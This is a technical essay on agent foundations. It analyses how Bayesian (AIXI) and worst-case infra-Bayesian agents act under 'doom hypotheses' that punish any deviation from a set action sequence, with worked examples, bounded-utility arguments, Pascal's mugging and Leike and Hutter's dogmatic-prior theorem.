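# How Bayesian and worst-case agents act when a hypothesis says "follow this sequence of actions or be doomed"

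## The two kinds of agent and the hypotheses that threaten them

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its surroundings a weight and takes the course of action with the highest weighted-average payoff. A worst-case agent uses no weights and takes the course of action whose lowest possible payoff is highest.

Under some hypotheses, an agent of either kind does well if it performs one particular sequence of actions and does badly forever if it ever departs from that sequence. There is one such hypothesis for "always go left", another for "always go right", and one for every other sequence that a computer program can generate. No agent can follow all of these sequences, so it matters which one, if any, its decision rule makes it follow.

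The Bayesian agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Nobody could build it, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Theorists use it to study how a reasoner with unlimited computing power would act. The worst-case agent comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced in August 2020.

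### Actions, rewards and value

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) have the agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

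A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A fixed sequence of actions is the simplest kind of policy, in which the actions don't depend on what the agent observes.

Rewards arrive for ever, so an agent needs some way to compare one endless stream with another. Leike and Hutter attach a discount $\gamma_t$ to each step, with the discounts adding up to a finite total $\Gamma$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is then its expected discounted reward, divided by that total:

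$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\right]$$

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. If the reward is the same at every step, the value equals that reward, so a constant reward of 0.2 has value 0.2. If the discounts are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step has value 0.5. After some steps have passed, the same formula applies to the remaining steps, rescaled so that the best possible future again has value 1. "Payoff" below means this value.

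### The universal mixture and AIXI

AIXI's weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. To forecast the next digit of a sequence from an unknown source, Solomonoff considered every program that might be printing the digits and gave a program $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. A ten-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. These weights, called the Solomonoff prior, express the preference for simple explanations numerically. Programs whose output contradicts the digits seen so far are discarded, and the forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

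The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The reference machine is the universal Turing machine (a computer able to imitate any other) whose program lengths determine the prior weights. For prediction, the choice of reference machine makes little difference. Changing the machine changes both the Kolmogorov complexity of a string (the length of its shortest program) and the bound on the number of wrong forecasts by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter argue that no theorem of this kind can exist for AIXI.

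Hutter extended the scheme from sequences to environments that respond to actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of observations and rewards for each sequence of actions. The agent's current observations and rewards cannot depend on its later actions, and some program must be able to approximate the probabilities from below, getting ever closer, though there may be no way to compute how close it is. This second condition, called lower semicomputability, admits all the computable environments and some others. The larger class is useful because, under a suitable prior, the weighted average of all its environments is also in the class.

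That average is the universal mixture:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu, \qquad w_\nu > 0 \text{ for every } \nu, \qquad \sum_\nu w_\nu \le 1$$

The standard choice of weights is Solomonoff's, $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\nu$. But the definition requires only that every weight be positive, so a prior that puts 99% of its weight on one bizarre environment and spreads the remaining 1% over all the others still counts as universal.

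AIXI is a policy that maximises value in the mixture $\xi$. When actions tie, the agent can take any of them, so one mixture can have several AIXIs. Because value is linear in the environment, a policy's value in $\xi$ before the agent has seen anything is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. As observations come in, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and applies the same formula with the new weights.

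### The worst-case rule

AIXI's guarantees depend on what learning theorists call realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent averages over. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a real agent is almost never in this position, because the world it has to learn about contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are even more complex. Kosoy made the same point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, describing the agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

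Their response is to let the agent leave some things without a probability. Uncertainty to which no probabilities are attached goes by the name of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. An agent that has it cannot take averages and needs some other rule, and the usual candidate is maximin. A pure maximin agent starts from a set $E$ of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set. Beside the Bayesian rule it looks like this:

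$$\text{Bayesian:}\quad \max_\pi \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi \qquad\qquad \text{Maximin:}\quad \max_\pi \min_{\nu\in E} V_\nu^\pi$$

The formulas differ only in that a minimum replaces a weighted sum. If $E$ is infinite, the minimum may not exist, and the greatest lower bound is used instead. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst environment. The name helps intuition but can mislead, because Murphy is only the minimum in the formula, not a being that the agent might outwit or deprive of resources.

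The "worst case" is the minimum over hypotheses, not over outcomes. Within each hypothesis, the agent still takes an ordinary expectation. If a policy receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise under some hypothesis, its score under that hypothesis is 0.9.

In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, the two rules lead to different actions. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

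Always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The two remaining policies (always saying "heads", and always saying the opposite of what the coin shows) never do better than "tails" in either environment, so the agent can ignore them. A maximin agent compares the worst-case payoffs, 0.5 and 0.25, and always says "tails". A Bayesian agent names the true side if COPY has more than half the weight, says "tails" if COPY has less, and is indifferent at one half.

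Maximin guarantees the agent at least the expected score it calculated, as long as the true environment is in $E$. The agent will do better if the true environment is not the worst one. The infra-Bayesian agent that Kosoy and Diffractor propose combines the two rules. It has a prior over hypotheses, each of which may be a set of environments scored by its worst member.

### Doom hypotheses

A doom hypothesis is one on which the agent does well if it follows one particular action sequence or policy, and badly for ever if it deviates. For a sequence of actions $s = s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$ the simplest version fixes the reward at each step as

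$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = s_k \text{ for every } k \le t\\ \delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad 0 \le \delta < 1$$

One wrong action permanently drops the reward to $\delta$, starting at that step. The stake is the value of obeying minus the value of deviating, here $1-\delta$. It does not shrink as the game goes on, because even after a thousand obedient steps the agent still chooses between a future worth 1 and one worth $\delta$.

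A doom hypothesis is a rule connecting actions with rewards, and it belongs to the class of environments just as a hypothesis about the weather does. Words such as "obey" and "threat" are natural ways to describe it, but they don't imply that anyone is making a threat.

A universal mixture must contain one of these hypotheses for every computable sequence of actions. If a program generates a sequence $s$, a slightly longer program can run it, compare each of the agent's actions with the corresponding term of $s$, and store one bit recording whether the two have ever differed. The longer program gives a reward of 1 until the first difference and $\delta$ from then on. It is computable, as long as a program can produce $\delta$, and it uses only actions already taken. It therefore describes an environment in the class, and every environment in the class has positive weight. A prior that excluded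 it would no longer be universal.

The construction also gives a rough estimate of the hypothesis's weight. Comparing the agent's actions with $s$ and assigning rewards takes the same number of extra bits, $c$, for every sequence, so under Solomonoff's weights the doom hypothesis for $s$ has a weight of at least $2^{-c}\cdot 2^{-K(s)}$. Up to another constant, the weight is also at most $2^{-K(s)}$, because the environment cannot be much simpler than the sequence: given the environment, a program can recover $s$ by trying each action in turn at every step and noting which one gives a reward of 1. "Always go left" therefore has a comparatively heavy doom hypothesis. A sequence that begins with a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has one with a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, and a sequence that no program can generate has none of this form. Which hypotheses are comparatively heavy depends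 on the reference machine, however, because a different machine can reorder the short programs.

Leike and Hutter use a more general version. They take any computable policy $\pi$, which may respond to observations, and define an environment that behaves exactly like a universal mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent deviates from $\pi$, it enters what they call hell, where its reward is 0 forever. Their "dogmatic prior" is a universal prior that gives most of its weight to this environment.

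### Where the comparison comes from

In the discussion under the introduction written with Vanessa, Diffractor (Alexander Appel, according to adamShimi's explanation of the theory) claimed that infra-Bayesian agents share AIXI's difficulty with such hypotheses. A reader had worried that a worst-case agent would use up energy just to stop an adversary from getting it. Diffractor answered that the reader was confusing several hypotheses that sound alike in words but behave differently in the equations. One of them was "you lose if you don't take this exact sequence of actions". Diffractor wrote that with a prior made up of such hypotheses, the agent's actions depend sensitively on the weights, "Just like with AIXI, really." The reply dates from after 10 March 2021, because Diffractor's earlier comments in the same discussion answer a summary that cites the AXRP interview published that day.

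The remark concerns an agent that has a prior. It doesn't automatically apply to a pure maximin agent, which has no weights that could affect its choice. Diffractor supports the claim with a few lines of algebra, labelled an informal proof, in which obeying yields a utility of nearly 1 and deviating yields nearly 0 under every hypothesis. The stakes are then about equal across hypotheses, so only the weights can affect the choice.

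### The running example

Suppose there are three doom hypotheses, A, B and C, whose stakes also differ. The sequence to obey is a under A, b under B and c under C. Obeying always yields 1, but deviating is worst under A, less bad under B and least bad under C. Following a fourth sequence, d, means deviating under all three.

| Hypothesis | Payoff of a | Payoff of b | Payoff of c | Payoff of d | Stake |
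|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All four sequences differ from the first action on, which keeps the payoffs simple. If b matched a for one step and then differed, an agent following a would receive a reward of 1 under B before its punishment began. With discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, that one step would raise the agent's payoff under B from 0.2 to 0.6.

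Because the sequences split early, the agent also gains nothing by switching between them. Once it has taken the first action of a, it has already deviated under B and C, so moving to b at the second step does not help under B and forfeits the good outcome under A. The agent therefore has only four options worth considering.

The agent has to choose a single action and cannot randomise. Leike and Hutter define a policy as a rule that outputs a single action. Diffractor and Vanessa also keep to deterministic policies, partly because a randomising agent would need a source of random bits that nothing else in its environment could read or interfere with.

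The table leaves out weights because a pure maximin agent doesn't use them and the Bayesian agent's choice has to be worked out for different weights. It also leaves out ordinary hypotheses, which contain no threat and under which some actions are better than others. A universal mixture contains many of these too.

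## Working out which threat a Bayesian agent obeys

Suppose a Bayesian agent has $n$ doom hypotheses. Hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the sequence to obey under it is $x_i$. Obeying has a payoff of $h_i$ and deviating a payoff of $l_i$, so the stake is $s_i = h_i - l_i$. As in the running example, all the sequences differ from the first action on, so an agent that follows $x_i$ deviates under every other hypothesis. Its payoff in the mixture is

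$$V(x_i) = w_i h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j l_j$$

The sum leaves out a different term for each $i$, which makes the options awkward to compare. Adding $w_i l_i$ to the sum and subtracting it from the first term gives

$$V(x_i) = D + w_i s_i, \qquad D = \sum_{j} w_j l_j$$

$D$ is the payoff of deviating under every hypothesis at once, and it is the same for every sequence the agent considers, so the agent obeys the threat with the largest product of weight and stake. The derivation uses the fact that value is linear in the environment, which Leike and Hutter prove in an appendix. The rest of the derivation and the numerical results below are calculated directly from the definitions and come from no published source unless one is named.

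If all the stakes are equal, the agent obeys the threat with the highest prior weight. Diffractor's informal proof covers this case. If the stakes are unequal, a threat with a smaller stake needs a larger weight for the agent to obey it. For example, a threat with half the stake of its rival needs more than twice the weight. A constant hypothesis has a stake of 0 and adds the same amount to every option.

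### Three priors for the running example

In the running example the stakes are 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, and $D = 0.2w_B + 0.4w_C$. With weights of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, $D$ is 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.23. Multiplying each weight by its stake gives 0.25 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.24 for C, so the agent follows b, because B has the largest product. The table gives the payoffs under this prior and two others.

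| Weights of A, B, C | Payoff of a | Payoff of b | Payoff of c | Payoff of d | Agent follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.23 | b |
| 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.512 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.212 | a |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.26 | c |

Hypothesis c is the most probable under all three priors, but the agent obeys it only under the third. If the stakes were equal across hypotheses, the agent would obey c under all three.

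A small change in the prior is enough to switch the agent from b to a. Moving a weight of 0.02 from B to A in the first prior makes the weights 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. The payoff of a then rises from 0.48 to 0.496, and the payoff of b falls from 0.51 to 0.490. The agent's best available payoff falls by 0.014, but its behaviour changes completely, from the first action onwards.

This happens because payoffs depend continuously on the weights, but the agent's choice can change abruptly. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so moving a weight of $\varepsilon$ from one hypothesis to another changes the payoff of any option, and therefore the best payoff, by at most $\varepsilon$. Even a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied options.

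In a near-tie, the agent expects, under its own weights, to lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong side. But if A is true, a has a payoff of 1 and b has a payoff of 0, so an agent that chooses b loses the entire stake because of a difference of 0.02 in its prior.

The product rule also depends on the sequences separating at the first action. Suppose a and b share their first action and separate at the second, with discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The payoff of b under A rises from 0 to 0.5. With the third prior, the expected payoff of b therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and exceeds that of c, which is 0.56, even though C still has the largest product of weight and stake. This happens because A and B both reward the shared first action, and together they outweigh C.

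In a universal mixture, many sequences share their opening actions. The agent's first actions therefore depend on the combined effect of all the threats that favour each opening, and the agent may not obey the single threat with the most weight.

### When there are ordinary reasons to deviate

So far the agent has had no reason to follow d, because deviating under all three hypotheses is never better than obeying one of them. An ordinary hypothesis can supply a reason. Suppose there is one under which d has a payoff of 0.9 and a, b and c each have a payoff of 0.5. Give it a weight of $1-q$, and split the remaining weight $q$ equally among A, B and C. Since the three doom hypotheses now have equal weights, A has the largest product, and the agent only has to compare a with d:

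$$V(d) = 0.9(1-q) + \tfrac{q}{3}(0 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.9 - 0.7q$$

$$V(a) = 0.5(1-q) + \tfrac{q}{3}(1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.5 + \tfrac{q}{30}$$

The two are equal at $q = 6/11$, or about 55%. Below that, the agent follows d and ignores all the threats. Above it, the agent gives up the ordinary gain of 0.4 and follows a.

At the threshold, A alone has weight 2/11 and the ordinary hypothesis has weight 5/11. Obeying A is worth 2/11 × 1, which equals the 5/11 × 0.4 from following d. B and C don't affect this comparison, because the agent deviates under both whether it follows a or d. They take up weight that would otherwise go to A or the ordinary hypothesis.

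Threats that call for different actions compete. If there is a single doom hypothesis with a stake of 1, the agent gives in once $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If a hundred such hypotheses split $q$ equally, each calling for a different first action, the threshold rises to 40/41, or about 97.6%. The agent could then be 97% sure that some threat is real and still take the action that is best under the ordinary hypothesis, because it has no idea which threat to obey.

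The threshold also depends on how much the agent gives up by obeying. If d were only 0.01 better than a under the ordinary hypothesis, the three threats would need a combined weight of just under 3%. Doom hypotheses influence the agent's choices most when it otherwise has little at stake.

### Why the size of the punishment has to be limited

The stakes in the running example cannot exceed 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the punishment under A could be worse than 0, so that A had a stake of $S$, with everything else as before. The agent would then leave d for a when

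$$\tfrac{q}{3}S > 0.4(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{1.2}{S + 1.2}$$

With a stake of 1, this gives a threshold of 6/11 again. With a stake of 100, the threshold is about 1.2%, and with a stake of a million it is a little over one in a million. For any positive weight on A, a severe enough punishment will make the agent obey A.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that the problem is worse in a universal mixture. The agent in the paper gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on each one, and its utility depends only on what it perceives. If that utility can be arbitrarily low, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee ever lower values, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. If it can be arbitrarily high in the same way, the expected utility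 of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity.

The proof uses the fact that the largest number that programs up to a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function of that length, while the probabilities of the corresponding environments shrink only at a computable rate. De Blanc could therefore construct an infinite list of environments in which probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

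The environments on his list don't respond to what the agent does. If utilities were bounded, these constant hypotheses would drop out of the comparison, since each would add the same finite amount to every option. With unbounded utilities, they make every option's total infinite or undefined, so the options can't be compared. The decision rule of an agent with unbounded punishments and a full universal mixture therefore doesn't select any action, including obeying the most extravagant threat.

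De Blanc lists several possible solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses and a utility function that no program can compute, but suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The expected utility then always converges. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

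Because AIXI's stakes are at most 1, a threat with a weight of one in a million can add at most one millionth to the value of obeying it. The threat can change AIXI's choice only if the other considerations leave the values of obeying and disobeying within one millionth of each other.

As the running example shows, bounding the rewards does not get rid of doom hypotheses, and the threshold depends heavily on where the bound is. Suppose the designers want the scale to include punishments a hundred times worse than anything that happens under the ordinary hypothesis. Rescaling the rewards to the range from 0 to 1 then shrinks the ordinary gain from 0.4 to 0.004, and the threshold falls to about 1.2%, just as it did with a stake of 100.

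### Which threats a simplicity prior favours

The weights in the running example were arbitrary. Under Solomonoff's prior, the doom hypothesis for a sequence $x$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(x)-c}$, where $c$ is the number of extra bits that the threat costs. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat this weight as exact. The product of weight and stake is then $2^{-K(x)-c}\,s$, and the agent obeys the threat with the smallest value of

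$$K(x) - \log_2 s$$

Shortening a description by one bit doubles the weight, which has the same effect as doubling the stake. In the running example, the stake of A is 1/0.6 times that of C, which is equivalent to about 0.74 bits of description length. So if the description of c is one bit shorter than that of a, the agent prefers c to a, even though the punishment is milder. If the shortest descriptions of a, b and c are 12, 11 and 10 bits long, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and the products of weight and stake are in the ratio 1 : 1.6 : 2.4, so the agent follows c.

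Since no stake can be larger than 1, a more severe punishment can offset only a limited difference in description length. The agent will follow a sequence whose description is twenty bits longer than its rival's only if the rival's stake is below about one millionth. Many of the simplest doom hypotheses will have the largest possible stake, because rewards of exactly 0 and 1 are easy to specify. Which sequence the agent follows then depends almost entirely on description length, which favours compressible sequences.

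Ordinary hypotheses also get more weight when their programs are shorter. If an ordinary hypothesis has a program ten bits shorter than that of the best doom hypothesis, it has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two hypotheses, the agent would ignore the threat whenever the ordinary hypothesis predicted a gain of more than about 0.001 from deviating. Whether AIXI obeys any threat under a reasonable-looking reference machine therefore depends on how the program lengths of the doom hypotheses compare with those of the ordinary ones, which the general theory doesn't determine.

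The constant $c$ depends on the reference machine. A machine with a built-in instruction for punishing one particular policy can make the matching hypothesis very short. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme case, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses it as a notable example of a universal prior under which AIXI fails to converge to optimal action.

### Whether opposite threats cancel

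A universal mixture that contains the hypothesis "follow action sequence x or be doomed" also contains hypotheses under which following x dooms the agent. One might hope that each threat has an opposite that cancels it.

To get the exact opposite of a doom hypothesis, swap its two rewards. The agent receives the low reward for as long as all its actions match x and the high reward from its first departure on. Let the original have weight $w$ and stake $s$, and the opposite have weight $w'$ and stake $s'$, where $s'$ is the payoff of deviating at once minus the payoff of following x. Compared with any option that deviates at the first step, following x gains $ws$ under the first hypothesis and loses $w's'$ under the second. The net advantage is

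$$w s - w' s'$$

so the two cancel exactly only if the products are equal. If they are unequal, what is left over acts like a single smaller threat, either in favour of x or against it.

A simplicity prior does not make the products equal, even though the programs for the two hypotheses differ only in which reward goes with matching x. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, so if the opposite threat takes one bit more, it cancels only half of the original threat.

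Such a difference may well be systematic. If swapping the rewards takes one extra bit for every sequence, every threat becomes half as strong and their order stays the same. In the first of the three priors above, the products of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.24 would become 0.125, 0.14 and 0.12, before any rescaling of the weights, and the agent would still follow b. If the swapped version were shorter, the agent would instead have a reason to avoid the simplest sequences.

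Partial cancellation can also change which threat the agent obeys. Suppose only B has an opposite, with a stake of 0.8 and half the weight of B. B's product then drops from 0.28 to 0.14, so the agent follows a.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is a universal prior in which the threats do cancel, at least for a limited time. It applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps and, in the simplest case, has two possible actions. The reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step, then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. All $2^m$ keys have the same weight because each is $m$ bits long. A program that punishes departures from "always left" therefore has equally weighted versions for every other sequence of $m$ actions.

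Under this prior, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes or receives during its lifetime, so all policies are equally good. The key scrambles the good advice from ordinary hypotheses along with the threats, so the agent has no reason to do anything in particular. Leike and Hutter describe the machine as unnatural because its shortest program has more than $m$ bits and because it has to change whenever the lifetime does.

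### Pascal's mugging and the many gods

These questions resemble an older puzzle, *Pascal's mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and they give a short description of a number far too large to write out in full. Under a simplicity prior, the threat's probability depends on the length of its description. The number of lives at stake can grow so much faster than that length that the probability multiplied by the number of lives can be enormous, even though almost nobody would believe the stranger.

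Yudkowsky also considered the reply that opposite possibilities cancel out. For example, paying the stranger might be what kills the people. He objected that an AI that calculated the probabilities would have no reason to find them exactly equal. Any tiny difference, multiplied by such a large number, would determine what the AI did. He did not claim to have a satisfactory solution.

The reader Diffractor answered had wondered whether the problem was simply Pascal's mugging, but Diffractor's reply did not address the comparison by name. The two problems are alike as far as the product rule goes, since both depend on weight multiplied by stake, and the same reply about cancellation can be made to both.

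Pascal's mugger relies on a vast stake to make up for the threat's tiny weight. If stakes cannot exceed 1, that is impossible, and a doom hypothesis can outweigh a substantial ordinary gain only if it has substantial weight. An agent with bounded rewards can therefore be safe from the mugger and still obey a doom hypothesis that its prior happens to favour. The agent also hears the mugger's threat, which may count as a little evidence, whereas a doom hypothesis has its weight before the agent has observed anything.

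The puzzle is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is rational to bet on the existence of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* frames the argument in terms of expected utility. If God exists with probability $p$ and gives infinite utility to those who wager for him, then wagering for God has an expected utility of $\infty \times p + f_1(1-p) = \infty$, where $f_1$ is the finite payoff if there is no God. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility, so wagering for God is the better choice for any positive $p$.

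According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have generally regarded the "many gods" objection as the most important criticism of the wager's table of payoffs. The objection is that there may be other sources of infinite reward, and they need not reward the same conduct. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a case very close to an opposite threat, a "perverse master" proposed by Martin in 1983, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Duncan reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view is that the objection is decisive, although he argues for what he calls its defeat, followed by its resurrection.

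The objection is weaker against doom hypotheses with finite stakes. If two gods each offer their own followers an infinite reward, wagering for either has infinite expected utility however unequal their probabilities are, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer one. With finite stakes, the probabilities matter. Suppose an agent assigns a weight of 0.002 to a god who rewards belief and 0.001 to a perverse master, with a stake of 1 in both cases. Wagering then has a net advantage of 0.001, and the agent wagers if belief itself reduces its utility by less than that.

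## How a universal prior can make AIXI follow any policy

Under Solomonoff's prior, the weight of a doom hypothesis depends on the length of its program and may be too small to affect what AIXI does. But Leike and Hutter proved that for every computable policy, however foolish, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it, unless AIXI expects the policy to earn almost nothing.

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. The theorem states that there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ in which $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal action whenever the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and continuing to follow it is worth more than $\varepsilon$ in $\xi$.

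Whoever designs the prior picks the threshold $\varepsilon$ in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent follows $\pi$ as long as the expected payoff of $\pi$ is more than one hundredth of the best possible payoff.

### Building the threat

The proof begins with Leike and Hutter's version of a doom hypothesis, which copies $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives blank observations and a reward of 0 for ever after a deviation. Call it $\nu$, and write $e_t$ for the observation and reward at step $t$. The definition is

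$$\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) & \text{if every action up to step } t \text{ agrees with } \pi\\ \xi(e_{1:k-1} \mid a_{1:k-1}) & \text{if the first deviation is at step } k \le t \text{ and}\\ & \text{everything from step } k \text{ on is blank with reward } 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the middle line, the events before the deviation keep their probability under $\xi$, and the blanks after the deviation have probability 1.

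The simpler doom hypotheses in the running example give a reward of 1 for obedience, whereas this one gives whatever reward the agent could expect from $\pi$ anyway. Its stake is therefore the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$, which may be large or small and can change as the history grows.

The hypothesis $\nu$ also has to belong to the class of environments that AIXI considers. It does if $\xi$ belongs to the class, which holds when some program can approximate the prior weights from below. A program for $\nu$ can then approximate $\xi$, compute $\pi$'s action at each step, and check whether the agent took it, so $\pi$ has to be computable. Because $\nu$ is in the class, it already had some positive weight in $\xi$, though perhaps a very small one.

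### Giving it most of the weight

The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture is still universal, because the only requirements are that every environment has positive weight and that the weights sum to at most 1. Every environment keeps $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, which was positive, and $\nu$ receives an extra ½. The total is at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, which is no more than 1 for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1.

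For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ has weight 0.5 and the old mixture $\xi$ has weight 0.005. The definition allows the weights to add up to less than 1, and only their ratio affects what AIXI does. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99.0%, for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.99%, for $\xi$. These shares stay the same as long as the agent obeys, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every obedient history the same probability.

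### Comparing obedience with deviation

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and let $v$ be the value of continuing to follow it in $\xi$. By construction the value in $\nu$ is also $v$, so the value in $\xi'$ is $v$ too. If the agent deviates instead, it gets 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$. Therefore

$$\text{obey:}\quad v > \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{deviate:}\quad \text{at most } \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

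With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, obeying is worth more than 0.01 and deviating is worth at most 0.0099. The gap is narrow because the calculation assumes the best case for deviating, in which $\xi$ predicts perfect rewards forever. In general, deviating can be better only if its value under $\xi$ is more than $(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon = 101$ times the value of following $\pi$. This is impossible if following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.01, because values cannot exceed 1.

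The same arithmetic applies to the three hypotheses of the running example, although their mixture is not universal. Let $\xi$ be the mixture with weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 on A, B and C, under which the agent follows b. Let $\pi$ be d, the sequence that deviates under all three hypotheses and has the lowest payoff.

| Sequence | Payoff in $\xi$ | Payoff in $\nu$ | Payoff in $\xi'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
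| a | 0.48 | 0 | 0.0048 |
| b | 0.51 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| c | 0.47 | 0 | 0.0047 |
| d | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Under the new prior, d has more than forty times the value of any other sequence. The prior still includes A, B and C in their old proportions, but together they have less than 1% of the weight.

The agent would follow d even if the prior favored $\nu$ much less. Since b is worth 0.51 in $\xi$ and d is worth 0.23, $\nu$ needs a share of just over 28/51, or about 55%. The share is set at 99% so that the agent keeps following $\pi$ after every possible history, including those that make $\pi$ look much less promising.

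The theorem concerns a universal prior designed to have this effect. It does not show how often a prior chosen for other reasons would do the same. But it does mean that no one can prove AIXI performs well by assuming only that its prior is universal.

### Imitating a policy to within any error

Leike and Hutter derived several corollaries. The first is that, for any computable policy and any margin of error, some universal mixture keeps AIXI's payoff within that margin of the policy's payoff in every environment, including those that no program can compute.

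If the margin is 0.01 and the discounts are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the steps after the seventh together carry 1/128 of the total discount, or about 0.8%. Two policies that act alike for seven steps can therefore differ in payoff by at most 0.008. This is within the margin, so AIXI only has to copy $\pi$ for seven steps.

There are finitely many histories of that length, because there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards. After each history, $\pi$ has a positive value in $\xi$, because $\xi$ includes an environment that produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever. The designer can therefore build the dogmatic prior with a threshold below the smallest of these values. The threshold may have to be far smaller than the 0.01 margin, which brings the share of $\nu$ even closer to 1.

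If AIXI has a finite lifetime, meaning that it cares about only its first $m$ steps, then for every policy there is a universal mixture that makes AIXI follow that policy exactly. Under this mixture, the policy's actions are the only optimal ones in those $m$ steps. The policy doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can list everything it does in that time.

The indifference prior, which also assumes a finite lifetime, gives every policy the same expected value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties. A dogmatic prior instead favours one policy, so making AIXI follow a different policy requires a different prior.

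The policies tie because, whatever the agent does, flipping its actions with all the equally weighted keys produces every action sequence exactly once. The probabilities of its observations and rewards are therefore the same under every policy. With more than two actions, the machine numbers them and adds the key's entry to the number of the agent's action, wrapping around to the first action after the last.

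### How intelligent is a dogmatic AIXI?

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average payoff over all computable environments, with the weights of a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

The score is the policy's value in the mixture before the agent has seen anything, which is the quantity AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

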